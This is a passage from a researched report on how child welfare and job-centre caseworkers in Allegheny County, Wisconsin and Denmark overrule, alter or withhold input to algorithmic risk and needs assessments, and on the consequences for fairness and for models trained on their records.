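Truancy reports led to a different kind of disagreement. A supervisor described teenagers of 15 or 16 who were reported only for missing school but scored high because of their families' records with other services. The supervisor argued that missing school does not put a teenager at high risk. This is a reason not to investigate the report, as with some of the high scores that Douglas County's teams discounted, but it does not show that the score is wrong.

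Many of these disagreements arose because staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted events over two years. In 2018 a deputy director of the department attributed screeners' focus on the immediate allegation partly to a lack of trust in the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that distrust was only part of the explanation. Some staff thought it wrong in principle to investigate a family because of a long-term forecast. Others were willing to consider the forecast but did not know how much weight to give it when a child seemed safe for now.

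One screener also objected to the tool predicting removal, because only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement is bound to increase the chance of removal. The same screener doubted that the tool was finding families that would otherwise "slip through the cracks", because it kept flagging families the agency already investigated every time someone reported them.

Workload can also be a reason to overrule the score. One supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening the colleagues who investigate. A more accurate score would not remove that reason, because the supervisor was weighing one family's needs against the time available for others.

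### Overruling a low score

Screeners also investigated reports that the tool rated as less urgent. In one case, a friend had reported a single mother of four children, aged five to 17, for using drugs and neglecting them. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation, the younger children, a truancy report a month earlier and concerns about the children's teeth. The screener would have recommended closing the report if there had been only one or two of these concerns.

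In another case, the tool recommended closing a report about a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The screener considered the allegation serious, noticed an earlier report of the same kind and planned to override the recommendation. The model receives only a broad category of allegation, so screeners can't easily pass on details like these.

### When the score does change a decision

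All four supervisors and some of the screeners said they used the score when they were unsure, and one screener relied on it more when in a hurry. Another found it useful for reports of dirty homes, where screeners may be reacting to a way of life different from their own. As in Douglas County, staff found mid-range scores of little use.

Some screeners said the score never changed their recommendation. But a researcher watched one of them see a high score and change a recommendation from closing a report to investigating it. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory rule. Staff knew that managers monitored overrides, and some admitted following high scores against their own judgement. Screeners may therefore overrule the tool less often than their opinions of it suggest.

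It is equally hard to tell how much the score mattered when a screener agreed with it. The GroupLens blog post *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), which shares its title with the Allegheny paper and was written by one of the paper's co-authors, describes one such decision. A relative had reported that a couple were using cocaine and had left their one-year-old unsupervised in a filthy house. A worker visited and found the house clean and the mother a year sober, but the father said he had recently started using again. The score was high and the screener decided to investigate, but the father's admission might have been enough without the score.

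### A score of 20 for a child in custody

A screener can have a good reason to overrule a score that may still be accurate, as in one case that Cheng and colleagues observed. A child who was in custody appeared at a juvenile probation hearing, and the judge ordered the county to look into the family.

One screener looked up a family and found several earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services. "I know [the score] is gonna be high," the screener said before running the tool, and the score was 20. The screener still wanted to close the report because the child was not living at home, so investigating the home seemed pointless. Closing a report with that score would require a supervisor's override.

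Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tool scored this family too high because it did not account for the child being in custody. But a long family history may well be relevant to the chance of removal over the next two years, and the child could return home within that time. The screener's reason is strong if the question is whether the child is in danger at home today, but weaker if the child will soon be released or has siblings still at home. To assess the override, a supervisor would need to know the release date and who else lived in the house. The published account does not include these details or the supervisor's decision.

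### What a software fault revealed

A fault in the tool let researchers check whether staff relied on the score alone. The software sometimes retrieved a family's records incorrectly, often entering a zero instead of the count of past events. Staff saw the wrong score and did not know about the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have given, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

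Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. If staff had followed the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been similar. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Investigators never see the score, so this is useful evidence that screeners had picked out families who needed help. But it covers only families the county investigated, so it cannot show how many others screeners missed.

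Staff were less successful at overruling scores that were too high. They noticed some of the errors but still investigated 57 percent of the cases that appeared as mandatory only because of the fault, compared with 66 percent of all cases that appeared as mandatory. Cheng and Chouldechova found the same imbalance after taking the allegations, the children's ages and other details into account. The percentage of reports investigated was 12 points higher when the score was too low, and about 4 points lower when it was too high.

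Staff may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly. Or scores that were too low may have been easier to spot, because when the tool left out a family's history, screeners could still see it in the county's records.

The fault provides only limited evidence about the reasons screeners gave in interviews. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated a score as wrong when it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, but a screener who discounts reports from feuding parents is usually disagreeing with a correctly calculated score. The fault shows that screeners read the records and did not follow the tool blindly, but not whether they were right to disagree with the tool when it was working properly.

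The tool still influenced their decisions. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have met the mandatory threshold, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45 percent, so the change was in which reports they chose.

### Are experienced screeners better at it?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that screeners may have caught errors because they had learned to read the records before the score existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether experience made a difference, using 28,736 reports handled by 76 screeners between December 2016 and December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior because each had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. Sixteen who had started later were classed as junior, and the other 49 were mostly temporary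 staff.

Among reports with similar recorded details, those handled by senior screeners were more likely to be investigated than those handled by junior screeners. The difference was about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and about 4 points at a score of 20. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. Their chance of investigating rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each extra point on the score, compared with 0.8 points for senior screeners.

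But the researchers found no clear difference between the groups in how they handled wrong scores. Access to the underlying records may therefore have mattered more than years of practice without the tool. The researchers could not tell which group made better decisions, because they had no reliable measure of whether a child had been maltreated. Supervisors said they sometimes gave harder cases to experienced staff, which could explain some of the difference in investigation rates.

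### Race and the decision to overrule

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff actually did between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or above and no one else. After the county supplied better data, the team repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which is the source of the figures below.

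| Policy | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |
| Decisions by staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The size of the gap depends partly on the threshold. With the new data, the threshold of 15 would have led to many more investigations than staff carried out, so it is not an ideal comparison. But under the much stricter mandatory threshold, the gap is also larger than the staff's.

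Staff were not surprised when the researchers showed them the original figures. They thought the tool gave high scores to families with many public records, and that Black families often had more of these. Most said they had reduced the gap unintentionally, by considering each family's circumstances. Five screeners did consider possible racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals. His dentist had not reported the family, and the screener thought this was because the boy was white.

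These explanations are plausible, but staff gave them after seeing the result. In July 2021, four of the nine screeners had been in the job for three years or less, so they had not made the decisions they were explaining.

A smaller gap does not show that the overrides were right, because a supervisor could reduce it by closing reports about Black children who needed help. The researchers therefore also estimated accuracy, counting an investigation as correct if the child was later removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 51.0 percent accurate and staff were 46.5 percent accurate. With the better data, staff were slightly ahead, at 50.4 percent against 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. An investigation can affect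 whether a child is removed or reported again, so better data would not have solved the problem entirely.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with a fully automated tool "purely theoretical" because the county never intended to use the tool that way. They instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced it. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced that difference by 3.3 points, mainly among high-scoring reports, where the default is to investigate. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool.

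Both findings can be true, because staff using the tool may produce a smaller racial gap than the tool would alone and a smaller one than staff did before they had it. But Cheng and colleagues' result suggests that overriding the score reduced the gap, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest reduction where the rules discourage overrides. Neither team tested whether overrides left the children involved better off.

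### The rules in 2026

Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the county still uses the tool, although the decisions they studied end in 2019. Under rules the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 now triggers a "high-risk protocol" if at least one child in the household is under 16. The default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve a decision to close the report. A score of 1 to 12 triggers a "low-risk protocol" if all the children are at least seven. The default is then to close the report, but staff can investigate without a supervisor's special approval. For other reports, the screener sees the score and there is no default.

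Under either protocol, the screen shows the protocol's name instead of the score. A screener who wants to overrule the protocol can't tell whether a family scored 18 or 20 under the high-risk protocol, or 1 or 12 under the low-risk one. The county says supervisors override the defaults "regularly", but gives no current rate.

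## Why do caseworkers alter or withhold what they record?

Caseworkers who fill in an assessment themselves can change their answers or keep what they know out of the file. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the risk score comes from records that other people made, so a call screener who disagrees with it has to override it. At a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, caseworkers changed children's scores because the scores determined which foster homes the children could go to and how much the foster parents were paid. At a job centre in Denmark, caseworkers sorted clients using labels they refused to write down, because they feared what would happen if other people read them.

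Many of these caseworkers had humane reasons for altering or withholding information. But doing so made their records a less reliable description of people, for colleagues and for any software later trained on those records.

### A needs assessment that sets a payment

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes two years of fieldwork at a private, non-profit agency that takes over child welfare cases for the state of Wisconsin after state investigators confirm abuse or neglect. Saxena sat in on 80 team meetings, of which 25 took place in the first 45 days of a case and 55 were later reviews of how to find the child a permanent home. The researchers presented early results in March 2022, so most of the fieldwork probably took place before then.

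They also interviewed 20 staff. Most case managers leave within two years, so the researchers focused on experienced people, mainly supervisors and consultants. Only two of the 20 were case managers, who visit families and carry out assessments. Much of the evidence about altered scores therefore comes from people who supervise or advise the caseworkers who enter the scores.

The assessment, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), has 104 items in eight groups. A caseworker completes it within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. Foster parents describe the child's behaviour, and the caseworker usually scores the items on paper while talking to them, then enters the scores into a computer.

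The designers of CANS meant it to help people share an understanding of a child and plan the child's care. In Wisconsin, software also uses the scores to recommend mental health services and a level of foster home, from 1 to 5, with better-trained foster parents at the higher levels, and to calculate a payment to the foster parents. Saxena and Guha call this calculation the CANS algorithm, to distinguish it from the assessment.

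They present the calculation as a misuse of a tool that its designers had built for communication. But state law required a standard assessment for deciding what level of care a child needed, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Summary of proposed rule*. The state's child welfare department chose CANS and adapted it with its author, John Lyons. The notice cites substantial research on the tool's reliability and validity. However, an assessment that is reliable when nobody gains from a particular answer may become much less so when the answers determine a payment.

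Caseworkers can see every item in CANS, so they can adjust their answers to get the result they want, which is what Allegheny County feared its screeners would do. Saxena and Guha found that new caseworkers in Wisconsin learned from experienced ones how to get a higher payment without attracting attention.

### Why caseworkers changed the scores

The most common pressure came from a shortage of good foster homes. If foster parents felt underpaid and gave up a child, the agency had to find another home, and children who move repeatedly struggle to form lasting relationships. Payments rose with the child's recorded needs, so a caseworker could raise the scores to get the foster parents more money, hoping they would keep the child. Saxena and Guha did not measure whether the extra money prevented moves.

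Caseworkers also thought that the ordinary foster care payment was too low for the work involved. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families acknowledges in *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026) that its basic rate is less than it costs to raise a child. Exaggerating a child's mental health needs was an easy way to make up some of the difference.

Some foster parents bargained over the rate they were paid. One supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next because they considered it their standard rate. Case managers felt pressure to score the new child higher. "Money is the key part of these decisions," the supervisor said. An earlier paper on the same child welfare system, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), also found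 that caseworkers changed scores when foster parents disputed the rate. A supervisor in that study complained that the agency was using CANS to "barter off children".

One change had a different purpose, to anticipate a child's needs. The child became severely ill around the holiday season every year, and one of the foster parents had to leave their job to provide full-time care. CANS covers behaviour over the past 30 days, so an honest assessment in the autumn would miss a crisis that everyone expected. "So we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs," a consultant explained. The altered score may have described the help the child was about to need better than an accurate one would have.

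Caseworkers also changed scores to match the available homes. When CANS recommended a residential care centre for a child with severe needs but no centre had a place, they altered the scores so that it would recommend a group home or foster home, even one poorly equipped for the child. This presumably meant understating the child's needs, rather than overstating them as in the other cases.

It is unclear how often any of this happened, because Saxena and Guha did not count altered scores or compare the entries with an independent assessment of the children. The agency's data specialists told them about several cases in which payments kept rising, and attributed the increases to gaming. But payments would also rise if a child's needs really grew.

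Incentives can also push scores down. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which caseworkers were much less likely than clinical therapists to record mental health needs on CANS. Therapists have more training in recognising these needs and earn money by treating them, while a caseworker who records a need has to find a service and make the appointments.

### When a child gets better

Wisconsin still uses CANS to set the supplemental rate for foster parents, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families website. Foster parents certified above the lowest level receive a basic monthly amount based on the child's age, plus a supplement for needs beyond those of a typical child. The state may add an exceptional payment, but the total cannot exceed $2,000 a month.

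Suppose an eight-year-old arrives who hits other children, sleeps badly and can't be left alone. The $495 basic rate in the table is Wisconsin's for 2026. The supplements are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Assessment | Basic rate | Supplement | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after arrival | $495 | $600 | $1,095 |
| First rescoring, six months later | $495 | $350 | $845 |
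| Second rescoring, after a year | $495 | $100 | $595 |

In the first six months, the foster parents drive the child to therapy every week, find a swimming club and sit up at night. The child fights less, so the caseworker records fewer needs, and the payment drops by $250. The foster parents carry on as before, and by the second rescoring the child sleeps well and has made friends. The payment drops by another $250, to just over half the original amount.

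A supervisor told Saxena and Guha that foster parents who did an exceptional job were paid half the rate of others who put in no energy. The supervisor thought the system should reward good care. Saxena and Guha argue that the calculation also encourages worse behaviour, because foster parents lose money when a child improves.

Lowering the payment can be reasonable, because the supplement covers extra care and a child who has recovered may need less of it. Policymakers also expected costs to fall as good care reduced children's needs. But CANS records how the child behaves, not how much work it takes to keep the child well. If the child is calm only because of the weekly therapy and the careful evenings, the foster parents lose money for work they still do. A caseworker can protect them by leaving the old scores in place, but the record then shows no improvement from a year of good care.

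### The labels that Danish caseworkers kept to themselves

Caseworkers in the Danish job centre had to assign each person receiving cash benefits to one of two legal categories, but the categories gave them too little information. They seldom had a number to adjust.

*We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) is based on a total of four weeks of fieldwork at the centre between autumn 2018 and spring 2019. *Discretion and Public Digitalisation* (Petersen, 2021) identifies the centre's location as Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen. The researchers followed seven caseworkers through their meetings, paperwork and lunches, usually for a day, then observed them again and interviewed them for an hour or more. Only two of the seven were trained social workers. The others included a teacher, a former sales manager and a substance abuse counsellor.

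Caseworkers put a client in match group 2.2, "ready to work", if they judged that the person could take a full-time job within three months. People in this group had to apply for at least two jobs a week, and the centre could suspend their benefits if they did not. Group 2.3, "ready for activation measures", was for people whose other problems needed attention first, and who might take a course or have their ability to work assessed. Danish law has since renumbered the groups 6.2 and 6.3.

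Many people did not fit either group. To put someone in group 2.3, a caseworker needed medical records or other documents, which could be slow to arrive or might not exist. The government also wanted to move 20,700 people from group 2.3 to group 2.2, and managers restricted moves in the other direction. "You have to be almost dead before you can become a 2.3," one caseworker said. Another was baffled to find a man in group 2.2 who had not worked for eight years.

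So caseworkers added their own labels when they talked to each other. The table gives some of the labels that Petersen and colleagues heard.

| Spoken label | Official group | Whom caseworkers meant |
|---|---|---|
| "Light" or "good" 2.2 | Ready to work | People who could work, including those who wanted a job and those who seemed lazy |
| "Heavy" or "bad" 2.2 | Ready to work | People who had been at the centre for a long time, were hard to help or did not belong in the group |
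| "Best" 2.3 | Ready for activation measures | People who were willing to work and close to moving into group 2.2 |
| "Heavy" or "permanent" 2.3 | Ready for activation measures | People with mental illness, addiction or a violent background, but also people who complained |

These labels affected what happened to clients. One caseworker invited only the "best 2.3's" to a course on job skills. Teams used the labels to pass clients to colleagues who were good at handling problems such as addiction, and to warn each other about people who might be violent.

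Caseworkers also used them to decide how strictly to apply the law. A "heavy" client whom the researchers call Lene found it hard even to get up in the morning. The law required her to apply for four jobs over two weeks, but her caseworker asked her to apply for only two. The caseworker knew the law did not allow this, but expected Lene to "snap" if the centre stopped her benefits.

### Why they would not write the labels down

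The caseworkers thought that recording the labels would be wrong, not impossible. Clients have a right to read their files, and one caseworker asked how anyone would feel to discover that officials called them "heavy" or "light".

Caseworkers also worried that readers who didn't know why a label was used would misunderstand it. Colleagues might take "heavy" to mean that someone needed patience, but a consultant or programmer who saw it in a file might read it as a judgment of the person. The caseworkers admitted that the language was "not so nice" and kept it within the team.

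The caseworkers' most persuasive reason was that people change. One feared that clients would have a bad label "stuck with them for too long". Another took over a client whom a colleague had described as aggressive, but she didn't find the client aggressive. She could easily drop the label because her colleague had only said it aloud, whereas a label in the client's file might have remained there for years.

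But labels can also follow clients without being written down. Caseworkers passed them on by word of mouth when they handed over a case, and could look up a client's previous caseworkers in the computer system. Keeping labels out of the file protected clients from some harms but exposed them to others, because a client can read a written label and object to it but can hardly challenge one that colleagues exchange at lunch.

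Altering or withholding information also protected the caseworkers. A note explaining why Lene applied for only two jobs would have shown that her caseworker had broken the rules, and a client who read the word "psychopath" would probably have complained. The caseworkers' moral reasons may well have been sincere, but Petersen and colleagues set out to describe the reasons caseworkers gave, not to test whether these were their real or only reasons.

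### Gaming, repair work, advocacy and concealment

Researchers describe these practices as gaming, repair work, advocacy or concealment, and the choice of word can prejudge whether they are justified. Gaming an assessment means choosing answers to get a particular result, whether or not they are accurate. Repair work is the extra labour of fixing what a tool disrupts. Advocacy is acting for a particular person's interests, and concealment is keeping information from people who would otherwise see it. The same act can be all four, because gaming refers to a method, repair work and advocacy refer to a purpose, and concealment refers to the effect on what other people can see.

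The caseworker who raised a child's scores before a seasonal crisis was gaming CANS, but was also acting on the child's behalf and making up for the tool's failure to look back more than 30 days. Saxena and Guha prefer to call altering scores "repair work" because caseworkers were trying to make the tool work for the people it was supposed to serve.

Some caseworkers altered scores for reasons that had little to do with the child's needs. When a foster parent demanded $1,500, the caseworker raised the scores to match. The caseworker may have wanted to save the placement, but the foster parent's bargaining decided the amount. Staff also altered scores to fit a home that was poorly equipped for a child, which fixed the agency's paperwork without solving the child's problem.

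Lene's caseworker was an advocate who also concealed the missing applications from the team responsible for stopping benefits. The Danish labels are mainly a case of concealment, because caseworkers could keep them out of the file without entering anything false. Some official entries were still misleading. Caseworkers placed in group 2.2 people they considered unfit for work, because the rules demanded documents the caseworkers did not have.

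### The case against, and what caseworkers reply

Through these practices, caseworkers can treat similar people differently. A foster parent who accepts the first offer may get less than one who argues, even if the children need the same care. Lene's caseworker bent the rule for her, but someone just as ill with a stricter caseworker might have lost her benefits. The Danish caseworkers also called some clients lazy or suspected them of cheating, and treated them accordingly. Like the Boston housing officials whom Lipsky described, caseworkers can quietly disadvantage some people as well as help those they sympathise with.

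Hidden decisions are also hard to correct. A child's lawyer who reads the file cannot tell that staff altered the scores because no suitable home was available. Successful workarounds make flawed rules look more workable than they are. If caseworkers keep making up the difference, policymakers may not realise that the basic rate is too low.

Because the scores also determine services, altered scores led the agency to send some children to individual therapy and other services they did not need. An underfunded system had to pay for these services, which may have left less for other children.

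Critics can add that foster parents have official ways to ask for more money. Under Wisconsin's current rules, they can request a new rate at any time, discuss it with the agency's director and appeal at a hearing. They could ask for the exceptional payment by arguing that the supplement doesn't cover all of the child's needs. An open request would leave a record of the real reason and give the state a chance to refuse.

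The agency's program director rejected the accusation, saying, "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm." In the director's view, government policy is full of contradictions, and it is caseworkers' job to make sense of it. They interpret CANS as they would any other policy and "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people".

This defence is close to what Lipsky and later Evans and Harris argued about contradictory rules. It is strong where an item calls for judgement, because two honest caseworkers may disagree about how serious a child's anxiety is, and one of them may reasonably give the child the benefit of the doubt. It is weaker when a caseworker records behaviour that nobody has seen, because that changes the facts other people will rely on rather than interpreting a rule.

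Caseworkers have a better argument, which is that delay can do harm. Foster parents who have to give up a job next month may not be able to wait for a hearing, and a child who loses a home cannot easily get it back. Danish caseworkers could also argue that Lene needed leniency before her medical records arrived. These arguments justify acting quickly in an emergency, but they do not explain why the agency could not record the reason afterwards, except that the rules might then forbid the practice.

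As a compromise, Danish caseworkers could record facts instead of labels such as "heavy". They could write that a client has not worked for eight years, or became upset when asked about their health. A colleague would still learn something useful, and the client could correct a mistake. This would not help where the fact itself is damaging, such as a smell of alcohol at a meeting.

### What a later model would learn

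A model trained on altered CANS scores would treat them as accurate descriptions of children. If caseworkers raised scores for foster parents who bargained, the model might learn that children in those homes were unusually ill. If caseworkers kept scores high after children recovered, it might learn that therapy and good foster care made little difference. And if staff changed scores to match the available homes, the model could learn to recommend whichever homes the agency had.

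However, altered scores may still be useful for prediction. The scores that staff raised before the seasonal crisis were based on their knowledge of what was coming, so a model might predict the crisis better with them than with accurate ones. But nobody could tell from the data whether a score reflected the child's behaviour, a caseworker's forecast or a negotiation over money.

In Denmark, computer scientists on the same research project were trying to predict long-term unemployment from the job centre's records, and they needed to know which cases had ended with a job. They found that the most common recorded reason for someone leaving a match group was "other" or a change to another match group, which was little help.

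The missing outcomes may matter more than the missing labels. A model could pick up some of what caseworkers meant by "heavy" from other information, such as years without work, although Petersen and colleagues point out that not everyone unemployed for a long time was necessarily "heavy". But it can't learn to predict who finds work if the records don't show who did. Adding the labels might even make the model worse in one respect, because it could reproduce a caseworker's passing opinion that someone was lazy. Knowing that the centre planned to introduce AI made the caseworkers more reluctant to write down their judgements.

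### Do case notes tell a different story from scores?

Child welfare workers usually write notes as well as fill in assessments, so researchers can check whether the two agree. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* re-examined data on 2,000 investigations in Washington State, where caseworkers had scored families on a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model. The data came from a project that reported in 2002, so the form and practices they describe are old.

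The scores and the notes often disagreed, although the same caseworker normally wrote both. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form showed "no risk" for that item in 31.5 percent of cases. When they described a lack of basic resources, the figure was 22.6 percent. These disagreements do not show that anyone manipulated the scores, since a caseworker might record on the form that abuse had occurred and explain in the notes that a parent had since made the child safe.

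The same researchers found that a parent's "cooperation with agency" was among the strongest predictors of a family's overall risk rating. Caseworkers scored cooperation without input from the parents. A parent who argued with a clumsy caseworker could therefore look like a danger to the child. A model trained on these ratings could learn to reproduce the caseworker's impression, even if the caseworker had filled in the form honestly.

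In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained models on assessment scores and on notes to see which better predicted whether children would return to their parents. The data covered 277 families who left a family support programme at an agency in a Midwestern state between 2018 and 2022. The scores came from two assessments other than CANS. Parents completed one about their attitudes to raising children, and caseworkers completed the other about how the family was coping. The researchers used software to sort the words in the notes into 19 topics, then measured how much of each family's file dealt with each topic.

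The best model trained only on scores was right about 86 percent of families, but predicting that every child would go home would have been right more than 80 percent of the time. The model identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which the child did not go home. The best model trained on notes identified 35.7 percent of those cases, but it was right about only 70 percent of families overall. Combining the notes with the scores did not help.

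These percentages rest on very few families. The published sample sizes and error rates imply that the scores model was tested on six families whose children did not go home, and identified one of them. The notes model identified five out of 14. It also wrongly flagged 16 other families, so it was right about five of the 21 it flagged. Picking 21 families at random from the same test group would find three or four on average. The experiment is too small to show that notes are better than scores, and Moon and colleagues conclude that neither is suitable for predicting these outcomes.

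They suggest that the scores may have failed partly because of who filled them in. Parents wanted their children back, and the caseworkers belonged to a team whose job was to reunite families, so both had a reason to give favourable answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Scores were also missing for some families because the parents refused the assessment, were in prison or could not be found. These may have been some of the families least likely to get their children back, and a model cannot learn much about families missing from its data. The outcome was also partly a court's decision, not simply a measure of how safe the home was.

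Moon and colleagues found gaps in case notes. One caseworker might describe a child's feelings on the drive to see a parent, while another might record only the travel arrangements. Caseworkers also left out details during criminal investigations, and said in the file that they had. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) likewise cautions against using such notes in language-processing systems, because of limits and biases in what caseworkers write.

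Caseworkers would still have reasons to alter or withhold information if notes replaced scores. If a model used the notes to set a foster parent's payment, caseworkers who now raise the scores would have the same reasons to describe the child as more troubled.

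## How have Danish caseworkers received predictive tools?

Danish caseworkers made little use of most of the predictive tools that researchers have studied, although many liked the idea of AI advice when asked to imagine it. Job-centre staff read what jobseekers had written about themselves and paid less attention to the predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Child protection staff tried several models in tests, but no municipality fully adopted one. Researchers studying those models mainly interviewed managers and developers, so there is much less evidence of what the caseworkers thought.

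### The national prediction of long-term unemployment

*A Danish Profiling System* (2004) describes an early model for predicting unemployment. When a person first visited the employment office, the model estimated whether they would be out of work for more than another six months. Caseworkers based their plans for the person partly on this prediction.

A later national tool ran from the end of 2015. The Danish Institute for Human Rights described it in a complaint to the country's Board of Equal Treatment, *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020). People who had just started claiming unemployment insurance could answer ten questions online about themselves, their education and their job search. The tool combined the answers with data from public registers. A machine-learning model compared each person with earlier claimants to predict whether that person would be unemployed for more than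 six months.

The caseworker could see the jobseeker's answers and one of two results, "at risk" or "not at risk". The jobseeker received the result too. The result did not trigger any decision automatically, but jobseekers rated "at risk" could expect more frequent meetings, and claimants who miss meetings can lose their benefit.

The register data included the person's origin, and the model associated non-Western origin with a higher risk. The Institute argued that this was unlawful ethnic discrimination. STAR, the labour market agency that ran the tool, replied that using it was voluntary. The Institute's complaint also cites a newspaper report that several job centres had dropped the tool during testing because they found it stigmatising and unhelpful in conversations with jobseekers.

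In June 2021 STAR staff interviewed caseworkers and managers at eight job centres and two unemployment insurance funds, as well as eight jobseekers, to find out whether job centres used the tool as intended. STAR (2021) found that some job centres used the tool to prepare for the first meeting and others did not use it at all. Caseworkers who used it relied mainly on the jobseeker's answers. For example, they liked to know beforehand when the person expected to find work, because they could then raise the right subjects from the start.

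Few caseworkers used the risk prediction to decide what help to offer, and some thought they could judge the risk better than a statistical model. STAR did not test whether they were right. The agency also had trouble finding people to interview, and suspected this was because job centres or caseworkers were not using the tool. If so, the interviews probably overstate how much caseworkers across the country used it.

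STAR stopped using the prediction in 2022. In February the employment minister, Peter Hummelgaard, told parliament's employment committee in *Profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2022) that the agency would no longer offer a statistical risk assessment for any group of jobseekers. It kept the ten questions, which 80,000 to 140,000 people answered each year. The Board of Equal Treatment had not yet ruled on the complaint.

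Caseworkers' lack of interest contributed to the closure. Data protection rules allow an agency to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and STAR concluded that there was no professional reason to keep a prediction that few caseworkers used.

Caseworkers elsewhere had objected more openly to profiling. *Profilering af ledige*, a study by the Danish social research centre VIVE, looked at profiling in other countries while STAR was developing its tool. Swedish caseworkers in particular felt that profiling reduced their autonomy. Caseworkers in Australia and Ireland, where profiling was separate from their work, resisted it less. Danish caseworkers may have had little reason to protest against the national tool because they could ignore it.

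### A vote on imagined AI

Caseworkers were more enthusiastic at a workshop that Flügge and colleagues held in 2019. The researchers briefly introduced AI and then presented an imaginary client. She was 40 and had two children, a background in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression. During the story, her status changed from ready to work to not ready.

In groups, the caseworkers discussed four decisions about a woman. Each person then voted on whether an algorithm should make each decision, advise on it or do neither.

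| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle start on an internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move the client to a less demanding internship because of her health | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Caseworkers cast 66 of the 86 votes for advice. Automation had much support only for the request for medical records, because some clients must provide these records by law. Caseworkers disagreed most about the decision on a less demanding internship. Those who favoured advice wanted help understanding the medical documents or estimating whether the client would complete the internship.

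The votes are weak evidence of what job-centre staff want. Only 21 to 23 participants voted on each decision, and nine or ten of those present had worked in a job centre, so more than half the votes on every decision came from people who had not. The researchers also did not ask participants to distinguish between a fixed legal rule and a statistical prediction, although automating a request that the law already requires is a much smaller step than letting a model decide who seems ill enough to need one.

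Some participants imagined AI fixing the most frustrating parts of their work. One wanted help working out what doctors meant in medical records. Another imagined Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, pointing out that a client had failed to complete nine internships in a row. But this caseworker did not want the comment in the file: "it should not be archived, I am still the caseworker". The job-centre staff who refused to write down labels such as "heavy" had a similar concern about how a file might affect a client.

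Participants also had doubts about AI. Several questioned whether it could handle the complexity of their cases. Some feared that caseworkers, busy with up to 50 clients each, would accept its suggestions without thinking. One compared this to relying on satellite navigation and then being lost in Copenhagen without it, adding, "I'm afraid that we will lose some of our professionalism". Another worried that caseworkers would talk to each other less if a computer gave them the advice they now got from colleagues.

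### Why requesting medical records was not simple

In 2020 Flügge and colleagues asked job-centre caseworkers how they decide in practice when to request medical records. Nobody at the workshop voted against using AI for this decision, but the caseworkers' answers showed that it was more delicate than the vote suggested.

The main difficulty was trust. A caseworker needs the client's cooperation, and some clients take a request for medical records as a sign of disbelief or a show of power. The same request may do no harm a few weeks later, when the two know each other. A rule that sends the request as soon as a client mentions an illness would get the records sooner but might damage the relationship.

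Medical records may also be of little use at first. One caseworker had recently held a first meeting with a client in a psychiatric hospital, shortly before the client's discharge. She explained that the medical record was not always the right place to start, because doctors may still be working out a diagnosis and even the client may not know how far an illness explains their unemployment. For arthritis, which is more straightforward, caseworkers thought a computer could request the records automatically.

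Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers, too, can oversimplify a decision when they consider it in the abstract. This is plausible, but the workshop and the interviews did not differ so sharply. One workshop participant had already said that requesting records depended partly on discretion. Another pointed out that a client might have lost a job because of cutbacks or a quarrel with the boss, and that health would then be the wrong place to start. The interviewees also had more experience of job centres than most of the voters, which may partly explain the difference.

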